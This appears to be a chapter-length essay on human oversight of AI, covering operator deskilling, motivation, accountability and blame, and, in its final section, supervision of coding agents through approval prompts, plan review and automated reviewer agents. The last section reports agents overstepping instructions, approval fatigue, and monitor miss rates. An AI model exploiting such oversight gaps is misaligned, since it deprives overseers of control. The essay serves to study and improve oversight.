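Results from the Polish clinics are discouraging for the idea that part-time practice without AI preserves skill. Doctors there did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (47%) without AI, and their unaided results still fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent the decline. We can learn little from the study about the value of practice if the cause was something else. Few employers would give up AI for close to half of the work, so it would be useful to know whether a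 full week without it every few months preserves skill better than an hour a day.

Which skills people practise probably matters as much as how often they practise them. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

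A company that wants its operators to be able to step in should have them do the old job by hand now and then. It should also give them a system that has gone wrong, without saying how, and time them from the first sign of trouble until they have the problem under control. The slowest times will be more informative than the average. As Bainbridge noted of simulators, such drills can't include faults that nobody has thought of.

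Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that operators regularly work without AI, but this takes time that employers introduced AI to save, and many employers will let the practice lapse. Employers who know this will happen shouldn't count on operators to take over skillfully. They would do better to build a fallback that takes little skill, such as a car that pulls over by itself when the driver doesn't respond, or an agent that halts and leaves everything as it was.

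## Motivation and responsibility

An operator may be able to spot, understand and correct an error, and still let it through. Suppose a caseworker checks an AI system's decisions on housing benefit, and one refusal looks wrong because the system seems to have counted a student loan as income. To reverse it, she has to write a justification and explain herself to a manager who likes the system, but she can approve the refusal without being questioned.

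An operator may have the knowledge and control she needs but lack the desire to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues call this desire "fitting intentions" and count it among the conditions of effective oversight. Most operators who let errors through probably wish nobody any harm, but they have everyday reasons to do something else, and these can outweigh a sincere wish to do the job well.

### Reasons to let an error pass

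Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed some of these reasons in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave 12 people with experience of marking university work 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants started marking everything again themselves, and found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

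A dull job makes it hard to pay attention, and it can also change an operator's goals. All four groups in the study talked about getting the task done quickly and having fun, for instance by checking the tests that were easiest or most enjoyable to mark. The system probably needs the least checking on those tests.

Correcting the system could also feel unpleasant. One participant looked for mistakes among answers with full marks because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another tried to prevent students from failing because of an AI error, and found this more pleasant. An operator who follows such feelings will correct the errors that hurt students and leave the ones that favour them, so the final marks will be too high on average.

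At work, disagreeing with the system can cost the operator more than a bad feeling. Let *q* be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, *o* the trouble the caseworker gets into for overturning a right decision, and *a* the trouble she gets into for approving a wrong one. To protect herself, she should overturn a decision only if *qa* > (1 − *q*)*o*, which means

*q* > *o*/(*o* + *a*).

If her office treats a wrong approval as the system's mistake and a wrong reversal as hers, *o* might be nine times *a*. She would then have to be 90% sure that the system was wrong before reversing it, so she would approve a refusal that she thought was 80% likely to be a mistake. More training in spotting errors would do little to change this, and her employer would instead have to change how it treats the two kinds of mistake.

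Speed targets have a similar effect. If she must clear 60 cases in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, so a reversal that takes 24 minutes puts her two cases behind. The system's design can add to the pressure. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes research in which people came to rely more on AI assistance built for immediate efficiency, such as direct answers. When it later gave them wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

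Finally, intervening may seem pointless. If the caseworker never hears what happened after she reversed a refusal, she knows what the reversal required of her but not what it achieved.

### Oversight as a job

Oversight is a job for the operator, although employers usually think of it as a safeguard. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues therefore drew on work design, the study of how the content and organisation of work affect the people who do it. They derived 12 considerations for designing oversight software from SMART, a model by Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight named after five features of good work. The table gives an example for each feature, mostly from the software that participants sketched.

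| Feature | What the operator needs | Example from the marking task |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied work that uses her skills and seems worthwhile | A separate area for students who have only just failed |
| Mastery | A clear role, an understanding of the system, and news of how she is doing | A count of the students who passed because of her corrections |
| Autonomous | Some say in how and when she does the work | Tools for sorting the tests and choosing which to check |
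| Relational | Contact with colleagues and with the people her work affects | A board for sharing strange answers with other markers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load and no conflicting duties | No "accept" button on each test, so that she isn't drawn into marking them all again |

These aims can conflict. Three of the four groups wanted the AI to be more like a colleague, and one of them made it a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. This might make the work less lonely, but it could also make the operator more likely to agree with the AI. Some participants preferred to give up the freedom to change a mark immediately and make corrections later, because that freedom tempted them back into their old job of marking.

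Faas and colleagues argue that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though they accept that design may not stop someone with bad intentions. This is plausible, but their workshops recorded how people felt and what they wanted, not how many errors they caught. Enjoying a job is also different from caring about its purpose. A nurse may hate a monitor that beeps all night and still respond every time because she cares about the patient. An exam marker who loves collecting strange answers may neglect the ordinary ones. An employer who redesigns an oversight job should therefore count the errors operators catch before and after the change, as well as ask whether they like the job better.

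### A term of reviewing chats

The eight statistics tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 students grew tired of the work. Faas and colleagues held workshops with them after six and 12 weeks, attended their weekly meetings and gave them four questionnaires. The tutors found reading chat after chat repetitive, and they brought the task up less and less at their meetings as the term went on.

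Whether the tutors found the task a chore or a pleasure depended less on the amount of work than on whether they thought it would make a difference. They generally found the load manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the task. But one complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students and this didn't feel like helping them. Another described giving feedback on the assistant's bad behaviour as "a dopamine hit".

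In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far, which mainly told it to explain less context and give less away in its hints

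The filter and the sharing page were the most popular. Tutors used the filter to find more interesting conversations, and said sharing gave them a sense of community. They had already been passing anonymised chats around privately, so the page moved this habit to a place the university could supervise. Between the two workshops, ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other.

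Tutors praised the sharing page, but all but one rated the task as equally or less relational than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made tutors notice how little contact the task gave them with students. Ratings of tolerability also fell somewhat, perhaps because exams were approaching. Only eight people used the software, for about three weeks and with no comparison group, so the study can't separate the software's effects from those of the time of year. It also didn't measure whether the tutors' feedback became more accurate.

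The tutors still didn't know whether their feedback mattered, and after only one update their doubt was reasonable. Better software could not have solved this problem. A progress bar or a thank-you message might have made them feel better without making their work any more useful.

The tutors also had no common standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. If half the tutors ask for fuller hints and half for shorter ones, their feedback cancels out however carefully they give it. Software can show them where they disagree, but the lecturer or someone else with authority has to decide what the assistant should do. Faas and colleagues point out that until then, whichever tutor happens to open the conversation makes that decision.

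They also warn that a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like may lose some of the independence needed to judge it. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made the work more rewarding.

### One option or several

An operator can also lose interest because the system leaves her nothing to decide. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested this with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failing propeller. The participant then had seven seconds to pick one of six actions shown on the screen, for example flying higher or landing at once.

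*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports how responsible participants felt after a drone crashed in the tenth scenario of an experiment. Depending on their group, participants could choose from one, two, four or all six actions. Any others were greyed out, supposedly because an AI system had ruled them out as unsafe. In the first nine scenarios, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one.

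| | One option, compared with several |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first nine scenarios | Higher |
| Time taken to decide | Shorter |
| Feeling of autonomy | Lower |
| Feeling that the task was meaningful | Lower than with two or six options; no significant difference from four |
| Motivation | No significant difference |
| Feeling of responsibility for the final crash | Lower |

The gain in accuracy is hardly surprising, since people with one option could only go wrong by doing nothing. It would disappear if the system sometimes greyed out the right action. The effects on autonomy and meaningfulness grew over the ten scenarios, even though the videos lasted less than seven minutes in total. Motivation didn't differ, but participants had little time to lose it, and an operator who does such a job for a year might become less motivated.

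The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. Accuracy tended to fall as options were added, however, so the number of options may still matter. The results suggest that a designer can remove some bad options without making operators feel that they are only pressing buttons, as long as more than one option remains.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on a seven-point scale. Feeling in control might help people do well, but it is equally possible that people come to feel in control because they keep saving the drone.

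In the final scenario of the experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues, every action failed, so no participant could have prevented the crash. Participants with several options still felt more responsible for it than the others did. The researchers conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but it seems that people feel responsible when they appear to have a choice, even if none of the options would work. The researchers also warn that a designer could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, and their experiment suggests that such choices would make people feel responsible.

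### Having to explain decisions

Employers can give operators a reason to check an automated system's output by requiring them to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students using an automated aid in a flight simulation. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that students who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. The benefit appeared when students were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so an office that holds caseworkers accountable only for the number of cases they clear should not expect the same benefit.

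The evidence from professionals is weaker. In a similar experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the experimental condition, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already feel answerable for a flight, so an experimenter can add little. But the researchers found the link between feeling accountable and performance only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say that they feel accountable.

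Accountability may matter more when the system is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people who work with automation, and noted that nobody knew how long its effects last. In Wilkins's experiment, half of the 40 participants expected an interview after a computer game, while the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they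 felt to justify their decisions. People who believe that nobody is recording anything may stop trying, so the differences between the groups may be due as much to being ignored as to being accountable.

Accountability can also backfire. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability helps most when people know before making a decision that they will have to explain it, and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know what the audience wants are tempted to provide it. Those who learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision tend to defend it.

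The caseworker knows that her manager likes the system, so a rule that she must justify her decisions to him could lead to **defensive approval**, in which she accepts a doubtful output because agreeing is easier to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest a related motive. Managers may expect that the people they answer to will value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. They also point out that accountable people examine advice more critically, which would make defensive approval less likely. There is little direct evidence on how often operators approve outputs defensively, but many offices create the conditions for it by requiring a written reason for every override and none for an approval.

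It would be fairer to pick one in 20 of the caseworker's decisions at random, including approvals, before anyone knows how they turned out. Someone with no stake in the system could then ask her how she checked each one. She would be as likely to have to explain any given approval as any given reversal, and saying that she had followed the system's recommendation would be a weak answer.

### The moral buffer

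Some operators don't feel that the decision is theirs to explain. Cummings uses the term **moral buffer** for the distance that a computer interface or an automated recommendation can create between people and the consequences of their actions. She argues that this buffer can form when a screen keeps the people affected out of sight, when an authoritative recommendation seems to make the decision by itself, or when a playful design makes a serious act feel like a game. One of her examples is a military tool in which a cheerful cartoon dog offered help with planning missile strikes.

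Another example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant it to inform doctors' decisions, not to replace them. But a tired doctor who has often seen it proved right may come to feel that the computer, not the doctor, turned off the life support. The system is also better at predicting outcomes for groups than for individuals. Even if it correctly predicts that 95 out of 100 similar patients will die, the doctor doesn't know whether this patient is one of the other five, so somebody still has to decide whether to continue treatment.

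Cummings supports her argument with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Only 35% refused to continue when the victim was in another room, compared with 70% when the victim was close by. This is good evidence that distance matters, but the people giving the shocks were not acting through a computer. The drone experiment tested the effect of an automated recommendation more directly. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash but did not hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to have been lost rather than transferred to someone else.

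People with one option were partly right to feel less responsible, since they had less control. A moral buffer is a problem when an operator could change the outcome but doesn't feel that it depends on her. The remedy is to make her part in the decision visible, for example by having a doctor record a reason about this patient rather than the score.

Sharing work can have the same effect as a buffer. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* notes that they can also hand over responsibility to an automated system without realising it. Cummings therefore recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision. An employer can follow this advice and still use a second reader if each reader records a separate judgement under her own name and one of them clearly makes the final decision.

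### The moral crumple zone

An operator who felt little responsibility before an accident may receive most of the blame after it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

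The public does seem to blame people in this way. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed the driver more than the car or the manufacturer, even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people judged a supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment if the AI system was supervised than if it was fully autonomous. People may therefore blame someone simply for having the title of supervisor, whatever controls that person has.

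The pattern is not universal. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an accident. It also describes one in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and put more blame on the automation and its designers.

Some philosophers fear a **responsibility gap**, in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for blame. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks there is much less reason to worry about such gaps than many suppose. He argues that automated cars and military robots don't act on their own but in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage what they do. This is a good reason to look for a responsible human, but it doesn't show that the operator is responsible.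 A company may have put the system into use, an engineer may have set its limits, and the operator may only have watched.

Faas and colleagues share the common view that an operator whose stop button doesn't work is not to blame for the outcome, because she could not have affected it. The best objection is that she is to blame because she accepted the job, just as drunk drivers are to blame for crashes they were in no state to avoid. But this objection works only if she knew, or should have known, that the control was inadequate, and if she was free to refuse the job. A new employee whose company assures her that the button works has not made a choice comparable to a drunk driver's decision to drink.

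The crash in Tempe is a harder case, because the operator would have had time to respond if she had been watching the road instead of her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, although the company's safety failings had contributed to the crash. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved blame, but not all of it. A person who is at fault can still become a crumple zone if people stop looking for other causes once they have found her.

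Unfair blame is also a poor motivator. The threat of blame gives an operator a reason to check only if checking makes blame less likely. If she will be blamed for every failure whether or not she checked, she gains nothing by checking, and has good reason to find another job or collect evidence that she followed procedure.

### Accounting for what the system did

After a failure, someone has to find out what the system did and explain it. In the three-layer framework, this is the operator's task after use. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which a person must explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a court or an inspectorate, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Giving such an account is different from taking the blame, because it may show that the operator did nothing wrong. Expecting to have to explain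 her conduct can also make her more careful beforehand.

Suppose an AI system schedules scans at a hospital, and one morning the operator learns that it has postponed 40 urgent ones. Her report says only "system error". The framework distinguishes three reasons why she might not be able or willing to say more:

- In a **technical accountability gap**, nobody can retrieve what the system did, perhaps because it kept no log.
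- In a **socio-technical accountability gap**, the log exists and an expert could read it, but the operator lacks the skill or knowledge to interpret it, or has no motive to try.
- In a **governance accountability gap**, no institution requires an account from her or from anyone else involved.

The gaps can cause one another. If nobody reads an operator's reports, she soon has no reason to spend an afternoon studying a log, and after a few years without practice she may no longer know how. A hospital that sees only the words "system error" can't tell whether she lacks skill or motivation, and could easily send her for training when the problem is that nobody reads her reports.

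It could find out by asking her to explain an old incident whose cause is known, giving her a free afternoon to do it, and promising that a senior colleague will discuss her explanation with her. If she finds that an update changed the code for "urgent", she already had the skill and needed a reason to use it. If she can't find the cause, she needs training, a clearer log or a specialist to call.

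An operator's account of her own part in events may be unreliable, because people tend to defend decisions they have already made, and pilots have remembered cues that were never there. A note of her reasons written at the time of the decision is therefore better evidence than an interview a month later, and someone else should compare the note with the log.

Punishment makes honest accounts less likely. American aviation deals with this by partly separating reports from discipline. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A hospital could make a similar promise to operators who report that they approved something without checking it. It would give up the chance to punish some careless approvals, but it would learn about many it would otherwise never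 discover.

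## Supervising AI agents

A hospital can appoint someone to oversee its scheduling system, but the operator of an AI agent is usually the person who wants the task done. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, that person has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate.

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents. Before the agent started work, the developers wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They could watch and interrupt the agent while it worked, and they reviewed the code afterwards. Many agents also stop before certain actions, such as running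 a command, and show an **approval prompt**, which is a request for permission to continue.

The developers rarely watched their agents work. They mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. Those who noticed a problem halfway through often found it hard to correct. One said that redirecting an agent didn't work, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

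### One session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four exchanges between the user and the agent. In each one, the agent took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words on average. For example, a developer who wants an online shop to accept gift vouchers might ask the agent for a plan, then for the code, then for a fix to a failed test, and finally for some tidying up.

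The developer's agent therefore takes about 40 actions and writes 9,600 words, which would take her 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The agent may finish in only three minutes. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), half of all exchanges last less than about 45 seconds.

Suppose 22 of the 40 actions only read or search files, and the agent requests permission for the other 18. Most of these are edits and test runs, but one is a command that would add a voucher column to the shop's live customer database instead of the test copy. Only one word in the command shows which database it would change, and the line looks much like the others. Reviewing all 18 requests would take the developer a minute and a half at five seconds each, or 18 minutes at a minute each, which is six times as long as the agent took to do the work.

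Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If each of the developer's sessions lasts half an hour, she has 40 sessions and 720 requests a week, and spending a minute on each request would take 12 of her 20 hours. Very few of the requests are important enough to need a minute. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, about 13 of her agent's 1,600 actions each week would be irreversible, and she would want most of them.

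The approval prompts also cover only some of the decisions. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so the agent would normally choose the database. Knowing more about the task doesn't reduce the amount to review, because agents take more actions per instruction from an expert (about 12) than from a novice (about five).

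### Approval fatigue

**Approval fatigue** is the tendency of people who receive many approval prompts to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on it in the February study of autonomy, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What users of Claude Code did | How often |
|---|---|
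| Approved a permission request | 93% in the earlier article, 97% in the later one |
| Rejected a plan | 39% |
| Started a session with permission requests switched off | 25% of sessions |
| Let the agent run with full automatic approval | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Interrupted the agent while it was working | 5% of exchanges for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

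An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect operator would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. The rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a request because the user has already given standing permission. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had given it standing permissions that covered almost any command.

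Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

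The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. But fatigue can't explain why 83% approved a dangerous command when they had seen few requests. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. The shop's developer would probably do better with her own customers' data. Still, more breaks won't solve the problem if people miss this much when they are fresh.

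### Less care or a better strategy?

Automatic approvals and interruptions both rise as users gain experience. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would explain both increases. Alternatively, a long run of good results may have made these users complacent.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. Someone who approves each step can refuse a request or interrupt the agent, while someone who has switched the requests off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user's sessions each have four exchanges and 18 requests for approval, and she refuses 3% of the requests and interrupts 5% of the exchanges. In 40 sessions she steps in about 30 times. Over the same number of sessions and exchanges, an experienced user who approves everything automatically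 and interrupts 9% of exchanges steps in about 14 times. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different months and groups of users, but it shows that total interventions could halve while interruptions nearly double.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. And the agent has presumably worked well for people who reach 750 sessions, so they may have had better reasons to trust it than those who stopped using it.

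However, if step-by-step approval works as badly as the experiment with paid testers suggests, I don't think losing it matters much.

A user who has been approving prompts by reflex loses very little protection when she stops answering them. Her supervision depends on whether she still notices the few things that need her.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people become less careful at a later step, when they review finished code. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

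Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. The agents' changes had not become smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Approval also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that the agents had not simply improved.

The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers mostly comment on problems and would also comment less if the code were better. The code may have improved because experienced reviewers had learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Without one, it is impossible to tell how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

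### Seventy-one silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect: it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the last two, the code failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

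In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a positive balance instead of zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not necessarily reveal the defect, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although that sounds relevant.

One participant did nothing on the final task, which left 71 tasks with silent defects. The researchers traced how far each one got.

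| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The programmer did some checking beyond the required run | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the defect | 30 |
| The programmer fixed it | 26 |

Programmers also fixed two defects without a check aimed at the task's risks, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

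In six of the 43 failures, the programmer did no extra checking, and in 23 the programmer did only generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code. In five, the programmer tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one. In another five, the programmer misread evidence that was on the screen, and in four the repair failed. So in two-thirds of the failures, the programmer never ran a check that addressed the task's particular risks. Telling these programmers to check their agent's work would have achieved little, because nearly all of them already did and instead needed help deciding what to check.

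Programmers got better at fixing silent defects with practice, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing their earlier results. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised far more of the defects. Some of the improvement may be specific to the experimental setting, since one participant concluded from the results that the tasks might contain a trap.

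Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Asking a developer whether she checked a change more or less thoroughly than usual would therefore tell a manager more than asking whether she is sure of it.

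Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing a defect itself takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led participants to fix the defect in the other tasks. Measurements of gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successes from failures, so a company can't yet rely on a camera or a smartwatch to detect poor oversight.

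Programmers with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the evidence on deskilling, in that people who know how to use an agent still need to know the work.

The visible failures may have made programmers more alert, but only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from just six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up in a larger study, an agent's occasional obvious mistakes will do little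 to keep operators alert, because they may relax again after the agent's next success.

### Developers' shortcuts

The programmers in this experiment reviewed one small function at a time. Professionals have much more code to review and less time, so they rely on shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that professionals take the agent's plan as proof of what it did and passing tests as proof that the code is correct, trust the agent on things they don't know, and skim the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.

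The developers had reasons for all of these. One found that following and criticising every step was too slow, and put the effort into detailed specifications and plans instead. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests. A third delivered a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to the developer a month earlier, and read every line, but could say only that they "looked legit".

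A plan shows what the agent intended to do, so it can reveal a bad idea but not mistakes in carrying it out. All 71 silent defects had passed the automatic checks. Skimming the code works for errors that look wrong, such as a function with no purpose, but it would probably not catch the ignored refunds, because that fault is something the code doesn't do.

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. As with two human readers, this check helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but both may misread a vague instruction in the same way.

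Developers used the shortcuts selectively, letting agents run freely on prototypes but supervising them more strictly on code that other systems depended on. One approved every line of such code because colleagues would make decisions based on the developer's knowledge of how it worked. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 described their own habits in interviews, so the study can't show how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through.

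### Four ways to divide the work

Designers of agents can ask the operator to approve every step, only the consequential ones, a plan, or the finished result. The table compares these options for the shop's developer, assuming one plan and one result per session.

| The operator approves | Decisions per week | What she has to be good at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step that changes something | 720 | Staying attentive | Nearly every request is harmless, so she stops reading |
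| Only irreversible steps | About 13 | Judging an action in work she hasn't followed | She never sees a risky step that the software fails to pick out |
| A plan | 40 | Foreseeing what could go wrong | The plan may omit the choice that matters |
| The finished result | 40 | Finding errors in work she didn't do | It is too late to stop anything irreversible |

Approving every step requires the kind of attention that people are worst at sustaining, even though it looks like the safest option. It also becomes less practical as jobs get longer. The Next Web, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that requests to the company's coding agent, Codex, for tasks estimated at eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

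If the operator is to approve only consequential steps, something else has to select them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands freely. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions at the company, 720 needed to go outside the sandbox, and each would previously have interrupted the user. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and rejecting seven. After four of the rejections, the first agent found a safer way to continue, so only three questions reached a person. At that rate, the shop's developer would get about one question every two weeks.

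The operator is much more likely to read a request that comes once a fortnight than one that comes every few minutes. But the second agent now does almost all the judging, so the main risk is the violations it misses. It caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Anthropic made a similar system the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so requiring a person to approve every step as well would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

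These commands were clearly dangerous, but real ones can be harder to judge. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the system missed 17%. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both companies sell the agents they tested. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

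Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single commands. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve participants' success in correcting such actions to the same degree once they were visible. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' experience.

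An operator who removes a risky step from a plan never has to catch it later, but approving a plan doesn't help her notice a risky step that wasn't in it. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. A developer might approve a plan to "add a voucher column to the database" without wondering which database that is. Software could help by pausing the agent whenever it is about to do something the plan doesn't clearly cover.

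Reviewing results works best when the operator can undo them. Programmers usually keep old versions of their code and can test the new one before customers see it. Someone whose agent sends emails or pays invoices has fewer such safeguards. Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, published by the Social Science Research Council, led to a similar conclusion, that intervention is meaningful only if users can act before small deviations turn into serious failures.

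Agents can still benefit from human involvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which agents did better with a person involved than on their own. A person can supply preferences and context that the agent lacks, which is different from spotting one dangerous command among hundreds.

The four options also work better in combination. The developer could give the agent a test copy of the database and no access to the live one, so that the most dangerous request never arises. Willison favours denying agents access to data or tools that could cause harm in this way. The developer could then read the plan carefully, let the agent edit and test without asking, and save her time for checking the finished feature. She should try at least one case that neither the plan nor the agent's tests mention, such as a customer who pays with a voucher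 and then returns the goods.

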